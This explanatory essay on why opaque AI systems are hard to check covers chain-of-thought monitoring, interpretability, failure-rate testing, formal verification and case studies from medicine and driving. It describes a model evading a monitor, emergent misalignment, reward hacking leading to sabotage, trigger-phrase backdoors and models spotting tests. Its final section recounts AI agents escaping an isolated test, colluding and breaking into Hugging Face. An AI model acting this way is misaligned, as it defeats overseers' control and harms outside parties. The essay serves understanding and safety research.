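A chain of thought need not be completely faithful to be useful. Developers often have another language model read it and flag signs of misconduct, which requires only enough evidence to raise an alarm. Baker and colleagues, whose work Young discusses, argue that unfaithful reasoning can still be highly informative for this purpose, a property researchers call monitorability. Young's results offer some support, because the models acknowledged hints that involved breaking rules more often than hints that involved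 social pressure. But when Chen and colleagues trained models with rewards for exploiting hints, the models mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time.

Monitorability can also decline from one model to the next. In its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, published on 3 September, OpenAI reported that Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. It avoided detection in some tests, mostly ones in which OpenAI had instructed it to evade the monitor. OpenAI also found that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol. It found no sign of reasoning hidden in ordinary-looking text, and infers that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

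That inference depends on difficult reasoning having to pass through the text, which may change. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026), Astra uses a looped design, which lets a network run its activity through the same layers several times before writing the next token. It can therefore do more work without writing anything down. Several safety experts told Fortune that they worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the design further, until nobody can read any of the steps. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who now runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, called for an industry-wide standard on monitorability. OpenAI concludes that developers need other ways to audit models besides reading the chain of thought.

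### Will looking inside become a reliable safety check?

If written reasoning becomes less informative, the first route will matter more. Lindsey and colleagues are optimistic about it. They describe their method as a stepping stone, regard its main gaps as known problems that researchers can work on, and believe that closing them could make safety audits possible. The Jacobian lens, which came 15 months later, partly supports this view because it revealed intermediate steps that the models had not written down.

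Others expect smaller gains, or at least want to see practical results first. Kantamneni and colleagues found little evidence that sparse autoencoders are useful in their current form, but do not rule out other uses. Smith and colleagues responded to similar results by moving away from basic work on the method. On this view, a developer should choose the tool that works best for each job, such as a linear probe to detect harmful requests, without expecting a complete explanation of the model.

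The two sides disagree more about how far the methods can improve than about the existing results. One successful trace is enough to find a fault, but ruling faults out requires a method that seldom misses them. Blind trials could measure how often a method misses faults. One team would train some models to have a hidden fault and leave others unchanged, and a second team would try to tell them apart without knowing what kind of fault to look for. The published successes are weaker evidence than such a trial would provide, as Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge about their cosine example, where they already had a clear guess about what they would find. Even a good result in a blind trial might not carry over to faults that arise by accident, which could be harder to find than ones researchers put there.

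## How far can testing and proof predict what a system will do?

Developers who can't explain a model's outputs can still run it many times and count its failures, or try to prove that it won't fail on any input in a given range. Testing works for systems of any size, but finding rare failures takes many trials, and the results hold only for conditions like those of the test. A proof covers untested inputs too, but so far proofs have worked only for fairly small networks, and the requirement being proved must be written as a formula.

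### How many trials without a failure are enough?

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent, so that one result doesn't affect the chance of another. The chance of n trials in a row without a failure is

(1 − p)^n

The larger p is, the less likely a long run without failures becomes. Statisticians commonly rule out any value of p that would give the observed run a chance of less than 5%. The largest value that remains is the one for which (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

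p ≈ 3/n

After 1,000 trials without a failure, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is at most 0.3%. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero. But a chatbot that fails on 300,000 of its 100 million daily requests would still have about a 5% chance of passing this test.

Road crashes in the United States kill about 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated that a driverless car would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, because that precision requires data on about 96 deaths. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test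 driving alone could not show that such cars were safe before the public began to use them.

Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent, has now driven about that far, though while carrying passengers. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. According to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026), the fleet adds about 50 million miles a quarter, which implies roughly 320 million by the end of September. If nobody had died in a crash involving one of these cars, the limit would now be just under one death per 100 million miles. A single death, whoever was at fault, would raise the distance needed from 300 million to about 474 million miles. Waymo's main comparison with human drivers combines deaths with serious injuries, so it doesn't measure the death rate separately.

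The fleet provides much better evidence about common events. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against an estimated 3.77 for human drivers on similar streets. Over the whole distance, that is about 180 crashes instead of more than 1,000, a difference far too large to be chance. For crashes with a serious injury or a death, Waymo's count is about three, against an estimated 58 for human drivers.

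### When the car or the road changes

The 3/n rule assumes that the chance of failure is the same on every mile, but the cars and the roads both change. In October 2026, Waymo announced a new version of one of its vehicles (Waymo, 2026). That same month, it was extending its driverless service to nearly 250 more square miles across five cities within a week (Lambert, 2026).

A strict tester would start counting again after every change. If the company replaced its software once a month, each version would drive about 17 million miles, and the limit would be 18 deaths per 100 million miles even if no one died. Most updates probably change little, so the earlier miles still provide some evidence. How much depends on what the engineers changed, which can't be determined from the mileage.

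Driving is also harder in some places than in others. Waymo estimates that human drivers have 0.39 crashes with a serious injury or death per million miles in San Francisco and 0.10 in Phoenix, so ten million miles in Phoenix are a much easier test than ten million in San Francisco. The company adjusts its human estimates for the areas where its cars drive most. But those estimates exclude freeways, so comparing its cars with them can't support conclusions about freeway driving.

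Cars that share software may also fail together. Human drivers mostly make mistakes separately, but one software fault could affect every car that shares it when a power cut turns off a city's traffic lights. The miles driven by these cars are then not independent trials. If no such power cut occurred during the test, even hundreds of millions of miles would reveal nothing about the fault.

These are all examples of distribution shift, and small shifts can cause failures. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes racing drones that had learned by trial and error and beat the Swiss champion by half a second. After a slight change to the track, human champions easily beat the drones. The report also describes models that were trained on images from particular MRI scanners and lose accuracy on images from other machines.

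### Equal on the test, different in use

Sometimes one model fails under new conditions where another with the same test score would have worked. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) attributes this to the way developers choose models. Many models do equally well on the training data and the test, and chance determines which one the developer gets.

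They illustrate the problem with a standard model of an epidemic. In its early weeks, the number of infected people grows at a rate equal to the infection rate minus the recovery rate, so the early data reveal only the difference between the two. Suppose disease A has an infection rate of 0.4 a day and a recovery rate of 0.2, while disease B has rates of 0.6 and 0.4. Both grow at 0.2 a day, and nobody could tell them apart from the early case numbers. But the largest share of the population infected at one time is

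1 − (1 + ln R) / R

where R is the infection rate divided by the recovery rate. For disease A this is 15%, and for disease B it is 6%. A forecaster who fitted the model to the early cases might pick either.

The same thing happened with neural networks. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 networks to recognise photographs, using the same data and code and changing only the random numbers used in training. The standard deviation of the networks' accuracy was about 0.1 percentage points on ordinary test photographs and about 2.4 points on pixelated versions. Networks that checked photographs of the eye for diabetic damage also did about equally well on the usual test, but differed more on pictures from a type of camera that was absent from the training data.

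This is a form of model multiplicity, except that the difference in accuracy stays hidden until conditions change. A larger test of the same kind would not help, since the models are equally good on it. D'Amour and colleagues recommend stress tests that imitate the conditions of use. A hospital can photograph some patients with its own camera and choose the network that does best on those images. But the hospital has to know which change to test for, and a network that handles a new camera well may still do badly with a new group of patients.

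### What can developers forecast from size?

A developer planning a larger language model wants to predict how it will behave before paying to train it. One quantity is surprisingly easy to predict. A model's loss is its average log-perplexity per token, so lower is better. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that with enough training data

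loss ∝ (number of parameters)^(−0.076)

Increasing a model's parameters tenfold reduces its loss by about 16%. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes an accurate forecast of GPT-4's loss, based on models trained with at most a ten-thousandth as much computation as GPT-4.

But the loss is an average over all kinds of text, and a particular skill may hardly affect it. Suppose a skill matters for one token in 100,000, and learning it lowers the loss on those tokens from 10 bits to zero. The average falls by only 0.0001 bits, so a forecast accurate to three decimal places could still fail to show whether the next model will have the skill.

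*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) lists many tasks, such as multi-digit arithmetic, on which smaller models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jump often came from the scoring. If a ten-token answer earns a mark only when every token is right, a model that gets each token right with probability q will score q^10. As q rises steadily from 50% to 80% to 95%, the score goes from 0.1% to 11% to 60%. With partial credit, the improvement looks gradual.

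The reply explains many of the sudden jumps, but it doesn't make abilities easy to forecast. A sum with nine correct digits out of ten is useless to someone who needs the right answer, and the developer still has to predict q for that task. Developers can do this when smaller models already show measurable progress. OpenAI also used much smaller models to forecast GPT-4's success on a set of programming problems. On another task, judging whether a bet had been sensible regardless of how it turned out, larger models had done worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

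### Broad effects from narrow training

A system's tendencies can be even harder to predict than its abilities. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o further training on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't mention them. They then asked the model questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of these questions, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, such as claims that AI should rule over humans. The original model gave no such answers to the same questions.

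The flawed code alone was not enough to cause this. When the researchers changed the requests so that the user wanted the insecure code for a computer security class, the same code had no such effect on other answers. This suggests that the model had learned something more general than a way to write code, perhaps to act like someone who deceives users. A developer who tested it only on programming would have found the insecure code but missed the change in its other answers.

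Later experiments made it less likely that the result was peculiar to code or to one model. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, produced the same result with bad medical advice and risky financial advice, in models as small as half a billion parameters. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, found that a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks also became more likely to sabotage other work. Telling the model during training that the cheating was acceptable greatly reduced this effect.

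Researchers have also found part of the mechanism. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, used a sparse autoencoder to compare GPT-4o before and after such training. The largest effect came from an internal feature that is active on text by morally dubious characters. A few hundred examples of good answers were enough to restore normal behaviour. This is a better result for sparse autoencoders than most of those in the previous section. Developers could monitor the same feature in future models, but the researchers found it only after they knew what had gone wrong.

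### Behaviour that a test does not bring out

Betley and colleagues also trained a version that gave harmful answers only when a particular phrase appeared in the prompt. A tester who didn't know the phrase could ask thousands of questions and find nothing wrong. The 3/n rule would still be correct, but only for questions without the phrase.

A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) showed models records of conversations and tasks, some from tests and some from real use. Given one of each, the best model would rate the test as more likely to be a test 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people who knew the subject well. A model that recognises a test won't necessarily act on it, but in the experiments with the Jacobian lens, removing the patterns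 for "fake" and "fictional" sometimes brought out malicious behaviour. If a model does behave differently in tests, running more tests of the same kind won't show how often it fails in use.

Inspecting a model's parameters can also fail to reveal what it will do. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a model can hide some behaviours in it that no feasible inspection will detect. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) limits such results by showing that, if a hidden behaviour entered the model only through the labels of tampered training data, a defender with full access to the model and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can work out what triggers it. But the defender must already have those examples, so this doesn't provide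 a way to discover that a hidden behaviour exists.

### Changes too small to notice

A network that nobody has tampered with can also fail on inputs that random tests almost never find. A photograph in a common format for image networks consists of 150,528 numbers, one for each of three colours in each pixel. Suppose a unit in the network multiplies each number by a weight of 0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the results. Someone then changes every number by 1/255 of its full range, which few people could see. If each number moves up or down at random, most of the effects cancel out, and the sum typically changes by about 0.015. If each number moves up where its weight is positive and down where its weight is negative, the sum rises by 5.9, almost 400 times as much.

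An altered input that makes a model give a wrong answer is called an adversarial example. The National Academies describe medical scans altered in ways that radiologists can't see but that lead a model to the wrong diagnosis. Visible alterations can also cause errors. In a 2018 experiment, stickers on a stop sign caused a model to read it as a speed limit sign. Similarly, users can find wordings that get around a language model's safeguards.

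Developers can make a network harder to fool by adding altered images to its training data. They still can't tell from a finite number of tests whether some other small change to an image would fool it.

### How a proof can cover every input

Formal verification aims to prove that a model has a stated property for every input in a stated range. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) explains that a verification program usually looks for a counterexample, an input in the range that violates the property. If the program shows that none exists, it has proved the property.

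Many networks use ReLU units, which pass on their weighted sum unchanged when it is positive (on) and output zero otherwise (off). For any fixed pattern of on and off units, the whole network reduces to one weighted sum of its inputs. The network is therefore made up of linear pieces, and it is easy to find the highest value of any one piece.

Take an applicant who scores 18 with a lender that approves anyone who reaches 20. The lender wants to prove that no change in her income of up to £1,000 would reverse the refusal. If d is the change in thousands of pounds, a small network with two ReLU units might compute

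score = 18 + max(0, d) + max(0, −d)

A network can learn odd patterns like this one, in which losing income raises the score. Since d lies between −1 and 1, each unit's output lies between 0 and 1. Adding the highest values gives a possible score of 20, which is too high to prove that the lender would refuse her. But the two units can't both output 1. When d is zero or positive, the second unit is off and the score is 18 + d, which is at most 19. When d is negative, the first unit is off and the score is 18 − d, also at most 19. So the lender would refuse her for every value of d, including the infinitely many that nobody has tested.

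In this example both units are undecided, meaning each is on for some inputs in the range and off for others. With n undecided units there are up to 2^n patterns to check. Twenty units give about a million, and 300 give more than 10^90. Verification programs try to avoid checking most of these cases. They first calculate rough limits for the whole range, split a unit into its two cases only if those limits are too wide, and drop every part of the range where the limits settle the question.

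Tight limits save much work. In an example from Vorobyov and Ilyushin, two inputs x and y lie between −1 and 1, and the network adds x + y to x − y. The result is 2x, so it lies between −2 and 2. A method that treats the two intermediate results as unrelated gets −4 to 4, and such errors can grow with every layer. Better methods express each limit as a weighted sum of the original inputs, so the y terms cancel.

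Deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample, meaning an input that violates the property being checked, is NP-complete. Every verification program therefore probably has to either run for an extremely long time on some networks or give up and answer "unknown". In other networks, the range of inputs being checked may leave only a few units that could be either active or inactive, and a program may then finish in seconds.

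### How large a network can a program verify?

An annual competition measures what verification programs can do in practice. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the networks that year ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million. Programs solved a problem by either proving the property or finding a counterexample. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 2,575 of the 2,699 problems in the main part, or 95%, with 1,493 proofs and 1,082 counterexamples.

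That 95% depends heavily on small networks, because 1,080 of the problems involved two networks that classify sentences and have only about 4,000 parameters each. The winner's results varied much more across individual sets of problems, some of which came from a second part of the competition.

| Task | Parameters | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting sentences | 4,000 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Advice to aircraft on avoiding collisions | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
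| Recognising images with small transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 125 of 200 |
| Recognising images of 100 kinds of object | 2.5–3.8 million | 129 of 200 |
| Recognising images with a network called VGGNet-16 | 138 million | 18 of 18 |

Difficulty depends on more than a network's size. Some of the problems for the largest network allowed changes to only one pixel. Transformers, the type of network behind large language models, contain more complicated operations than ReLU. The organisers of the transformer problem set removed the problems that a simple method could solve, so the 62.5% figure probably understates how often such proofs succeed. But these transformers were very simple and classified only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly, and each problem allowed every colour value to change by just 1/255.

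The programs have become much better at verifying the aircraft networks. When researchers first tried, the proofs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2025, three programs solved all 186 problems with a limit of about two minutes for each.

In a set of 180 problems about images, the winner found a misclassified image within the permitted range of changes 131 times, although developers had trained some of those networks specifically to resist such changes. It also found counterexamples for 647 of the 1,080 problems about sentences. These are less worrying than they seem, because that set represents sentences as lists of 30 numbers, and a counterexample may be a list that no real sentence would produce.

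The programs can also be wrong. On the images of 100 kinds of object, a program called NNV reported proofs of 190 of the 200 properties, while the winner reported counterexamples to 29, so the two contradict each other on at least 19. Rounding can cause such contradictions, because most proofs assume exact arithmetic but computers round their results. Some counterexamples worked on one kind of hardware and failed on another. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) introduced stricter checks for the next round but accept that borderline cases may still depend on the computer. α,β-CROWN won again, and the researchers still describe the verification of neural networks as an open problem.

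Memory is another obstacle, because verification programs usually keep the parameters and their own calculations on a single graphics processor. Vorobyov and Ilyushin divided the work between two processors and almost halved the memory each needed, but on deeper networks the limits became far too wide to be useful. A second arrangement left the limits unchanged and reduced peak memory by 34–39%. Qwen3-235B has about 1,700 times as many parameters as the largest network in the 2025 competition, so savings of this size will not be enough to verify it.

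### Can anyone write down "do not hit a pedestrian"?

Even a much faster program would need a formula for the property it is supposed to prove. Writing one is fairly easy for the aircraft networks, which take in five numbers, such as the distance to the other aircraft and its speed. For example, engineers can write the condition "if the other aircraft is far away and much slower, the score for 'no danger' stays below a certain value".

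To prove that a driverless car will avoid pedestrians, engineers would need a formula that picks out exactly those camera images, each made up of millions of numbers, that contain a pedestrian. Nobody has such a formula, and if engineers had one, they could use it in place of the network. They would also need to define an acceptable failure, since no car can stop in time if someone steps out two metres in front of it, and to describe mathematically how people move, how tyres grip a wet road and how rain affects a lens.

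Most proofs about images therefore cover something much narrower, such as small changes to one photograph. In one set of problems from 2025, the camera moves by distances as small as a hundredth of a millimetre. Such a proof shows that the network's answer is stable for images close to that photograph, but not that the answer is right for the next street, or even for the same street at dusk.

Some researchers use a second network to describe the images. In another set of problems that Kaulen and colleagues describe, this network, called a generator, draws a road scene from the distance to a vehicle ahead and four numbers that control the surroundings. The program has to prove that the network being checked estimates the distance correctly from the drawing. This is manageable with only five inputs, and the winner proved 9 of the 21 properties and found counterexamples to the other 12. But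 the proofs cover only scenes that the generator can draw, and researchers again have to test whether those scenes resemble real roads.

Engineers can also restrict the proof to the part of the car that follows written rules. Suppose a car travels at 15 metres a second, takes half a second to respond and then slows by 6 metres a second every second. It travels 7.5 metres before the brakes act and another 15² / (2 × 6) = 18.75 metres while braking, so it needs 26.25 metres to stop. Engineers could prove that the car always brakes in time for a stationary pedestrian whom the camera network detects at that distance or farther away. They would still have to test how often the network fails to detect one.

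## When does an unexplained system become a danger to the public?

Neither testing nor proof can catch every fault in a large learned model, so some systems will reach the public with undiscovered faults. Opacity adds to this danger in three ways. Developers may miss a fault before release because they can't see what the model has learned. The person supervising the system may not know when to overrule it. And after an accident, investigators may be unable to find the cause or confirm that a repair has worked. But harmful systems aren't always opaque, and in several well-known cases a better explanation would have made little difference.

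### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, researchers at several American institutions tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that the most accurate models were neural networks. On one set of patients, they had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum into a probability. The AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

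The researchers also tried a system that learned readable rules. One was that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia. This was true in the records because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Without hospital care, they would have been at much higher risk than the others.

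Suppose 5% of asthma patients die when given intensive care, 20% would die if sent home, and 11% of all patients die. A model fitted to the records gives asthma patients a risk of 5%, well below average. If a hospital therefore sends 1,000 of them home, 200 die instead of 50.

Ordinary testing would not have revealed the fault, because the test patients had received the same kind of care as the training patients. The low estimate would have been correct for them, and removing it would have made the model's score slightly worse. The estimate becomes dangerous only when a hospital uses it to decide who gets that care. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, points out that the model is right for a health insurer but needs repair before doctors use it to choose treatments.

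The researchers were sure that the neural networks had learned the asthma pattern too. They could correct it in several ways, such as retraining without the asthma patients, but they feared the networks had learned similar patterns that nobody could see. For example, if pregnant women also received especially prompt treatment, a network might recommend sending them home. The researchers therefore chose logistic regression, in which they could correct the asthma fault by changing one weight.

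Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a newer readable model to the records of 14,199 of the patients. Like a neural additive model, it adds up the effects of the separate features, with ten extra terms for pairs of them. The model then converts the total into a probability:

risk of death = 1 / (1 + e^(−total))

A total of −2.2 gives a risk of about 10%, close to the average. A fever above 41.5°C adds at least one point, enough to raise an average patient's risk to about 23%. Asthma lowers the total, as expected, but so do chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, probably because those patients also received earlier or more aggressive care. The rule-based system of the 1990s had learned no rules about chest pain or heart disease, according to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, so nobody had noticed those patterns. Developers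 therefore can't count on a readable model to reveal everything an opaque one has learned from the same data.

In this case a readable model did prevent harm, because doctors could recognise a fault that a test could not detect. The model was also nearly as accurate as the old neural networks. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression, which the neural networks had beaten by about 0.02 on the same records. But another model of this kind, which Caruana and colleagues built to predict which patients would soon return to hospital, had more than 4,000 terms. They looked at only the six that added most to the risk of each of three patients. A dangerous term could easily go unnoticed in a model of that size.

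### A sepsis alarm that was secret but simple

Epic Systems, which sells record-keeping software to hospitals, released a model in 2018 that scores patients every 15 minutes for risk of sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages organs. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but an outside test in 2021 by Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues found an AUC of 0.63, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

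The study covered 38,455 hospital stays, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. The model raised an alert in 6,971 stays, but the patient had sepsis in only 843 of them, so about seven alerts in eight were false. It still missed 67% of the sepsis cases. The model identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics promptly, the group for whom an alert could do the most good.

Singh traces the problem to what Epic trained the model to predict. Epic identified sepsis cases from billing records, which vary between hospitals, and dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician responded to it, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict the cases that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised them. Singh adds that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but its definition of sepsis was not the one that matters to patients.

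The formula was secret but not opaque. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a kind of logistic regression with antibiotics among its inputs. If Epic had published the formula, a doctor might have noticed that an alert could simply reflect her own decision to order antibiotics. Epic told Fierce Healthcare that its customers could already see accuracy figures and information about the model's training (*Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*).

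Even a published formula would not have shown how well the model worked in a particular hospital. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the model's AUC in outside tests ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. Malcom explains in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis and more cancer patients. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies and found an AUC of 0.65. A hospital could have measured its own AUC without knowing any of the model's weights, by running the model for a few months with the scores hidden from staff and comparing them with what happened to the patients.

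Epic's second version is a boosted-tree model, which is harder to interpret than the first, and hospitals can adapt it to their own records. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. Its AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version. The more opaque model was more accurate in every system, although some of the improvement may come from the local training and from better definitions.

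The new version still needs local testing. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one health system had to set the alarm at a score of 14 out of 100 and another at 37, so a hospital that copied another's setting could miss many patients or get far too many alerts. At those settings, only 13–26% of flagged patients had sepsis. Wong and colleagues did not measure whether either version changed the number of deaths, so nobody can tell from these figures how many patients the first version harmed. More than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025.

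### Do explanations help people catch mistakes?

A doctor who receives mostly false alerts has to decide which ones to act on. In most experiments, explaining a system's advice has done more to help people use good advice than to protect them from bad advice.

In 2021, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues published experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. Everyone saw the model's predictions, and some people also saw its formula, a weighted sum of either two or eight features. Those who saw the two-feature formula were better at working out what the model would predict, but they did not follow its predictions more closely. People who saw a formula were also worse at correcting the model when it made a large mistake about an unusual apartment. The researchers suspect that the extra numbers distracted them from the apartment. This weakens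 the case for readable models, because a weighted sum of two features is about as readable as a model can be.

In a randomised study published in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2023, Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to diagnose patients with acute breathing failure from written descriptions and chest X-rays. Some of the AI predictions the clinicians saw came from a standard model, and others from models that the researchers had deliberately biased, for example by linking old age to pneumonia. The explanations of these predictions were saliency maps of the X-rays.

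| What the clinicians saw | Change in diagnostic accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 |
| Standard model with explanations | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 |

Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. The biased model lowered their accuracy by 11 points, and the explanations recovered about two of those. The true benefit of the explanations might be as much as seven points, or there might be none. Even a seven-point gain would leave clinicians less accurate with the biased model than with no AI.

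In a 2024 study by Prinster and colleagues, 220 physicians read chest X-rays with AI advice. Their accuracy depended much more on whether the advice was right than on how it was explained. One kind of explanation marked the suspicious area on the image, and the other showed similar images from past cases. When the advice was right, physicians were right 92.8% of the time with the marked area and 85.3% with past cases. When the advice was wrong, they were right 23.6% and 26.1% of the time.

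Explanations can work better if they make an answer easier to check. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) ran experiments in which 731 people solved mazes with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. In difficult mazes, people accepted fewer wrong answers if the AI drew its route, because following a line to see whether it crosses a wall takes much less effort than solving the maze. In easy mazes, where people could check the answer without help, the drawing made little difference.

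A highlighted X-ray doesn't offer a check like this, because a doctor can see which area the model used but still has to decide for herself whether that area shows pneumonia. An explanation is more useful when it reveals an obviously bad reason, such as snow in the picture of a husky. For the sepsis alarm, a note that the doctor's own antibiotic order had raised the score would probably be more useful than a list of 20 weights.

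Supervision can also fail because there is too much to watch. The National Academies cite research showing that human monitoring of robots breaks down as tasks become more complex and each person has more robots to supervise. They also point out that making a robot's behaviour understandable does not necessarily make the robot safe. A person may see that a robot is about to hit a colleague but be unable to stop it in time.

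### The crash in Tempe

In March 2018, an automated Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. A safety operator was in the driver's seat. According to the National Academies, the car's software kept reclassifying Herzberg as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, which delayed the braking.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the American agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed most of the sequence from the car's records. The sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at about 43 miles an hour. Each time the software reclassified her, it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it could not predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber's engineers had not designed the software to allow for pedestrians outside a crosswalk. They had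 also added a one-second delay before emergency braking, to avoid stopping for false alarms, and switched off the manufacturer's emergency braking system.

At that speed, the car covers about 108 metres in 5.6 seconds. If it took half a second to respond and then slowed by 6 metres per second each second, it would have needed about 40 metres to stop. It therefore had plenty of time to stop for an object it could not identify, if its written rules had required it to.

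Finding the flaw in those rules does not require knowing why the network confused a person with a vehicle. An engineer who reviewed them before the crash could have asked what would happen when the classification changed. Although the neural network's behaviour was hard to explain, a system that braked for any solid object in its path would not have needed to distinguish a person from a vehicle.

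A screen explaining the car's decisions would not have helped the operator either, because she was looking at her phone for much of the journey. People tend to stop paying attention to a machine when they seldom have to intervene. The NTSB gave her failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash, and it also blamed Uber's poor safety procedures, including its weak supervision of operators.

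### Has the repair worked?

After a failure, a company has to find the cause and show that the failure won't happen again. The second task was the main difficulty with Waymo's cars and school buses. In American states, drivers must stop for a school bus that has its stop sign out and its red lights flashing. In October 2025, the federal road-safety regulator opened an investigation after a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta drove around a stopped bus while children were getting off.

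Waymo changed its software and in December recalled about 3,000 vehicles, although the recall's remedy was an update they already had. But the school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year, five of them in November, after Waymo told the district it had updated the software. The NTSB opened its own investigation in Austin in January 2026.

Outsiders can see from a video that a self-driving car illegally passed a stopped school bus, but they can't tell whether it failed to recognise the bus, misread its lights, or recognised both and wrongly decided that it could go. A repair for one of these faults might do nothing for the others. If engineers could trace the decision from the camera to the steering, they could check whether a software update fixed the actual cause. Otherwise they have to count failures. By the 3/n rule, showing with 95%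 confidence that a car illegally passes fewer than one stopped bus in 1,000 takes about 3,000 encounters without a mistake.

Better explanations could thus have shortened the time children were at risk. But Waymo did not need to know the cause of the fault to reduce that risk. It could keep its cars away from schools while buses were picking up and dropping off children, as the Austin school district asked.

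### When AI agents attacked another company

A more recent incident involved all three problems. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company had meant the AI agents to work in isolation, without internet access. Instead, agents found ways to communicate and get online, and then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, estimates that about 1,200 agents took part in the unauthorised communication.

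Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and OpenAI had not foreseen that agents with separate tasks would organise themselves to do so. They divided up the work, asked each other for help, and sometimes dropped their own tasks to pursue what seemed useful to the group. OpenAI could have learned little about this behaviour by testing a single agent, because the agents influenced one another.

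There had been warning signs, however. OpenAI's technical report says that agents communicated in unexpected ways in May. A company team noticed some of this activity late that month, along with forbidden internet access, but the managers who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how significant it was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such signs.

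The agents' chains of thought also contained warnings. One agent wrote that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized", then weighed this against the goal of finding a solution. A person or another program reading what the agents were writing could have seen that something was wrong and stopped them, without any new way to explain OpenAI's models. OpenAI has since improved its monitoring, but with the benefit of knowing what to look for.

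The first repair failed because it closed one route onto the internet but did not change the agents' tendency to look for others. In early July, OpenAI's security staff blocked a weakness that the agents had used and rebuilt the affected service, which also erased the agents' messages. By 8 July, the agents were communicating again and had found another way onto the internet.

### How far could investigators reconstruct the motives?

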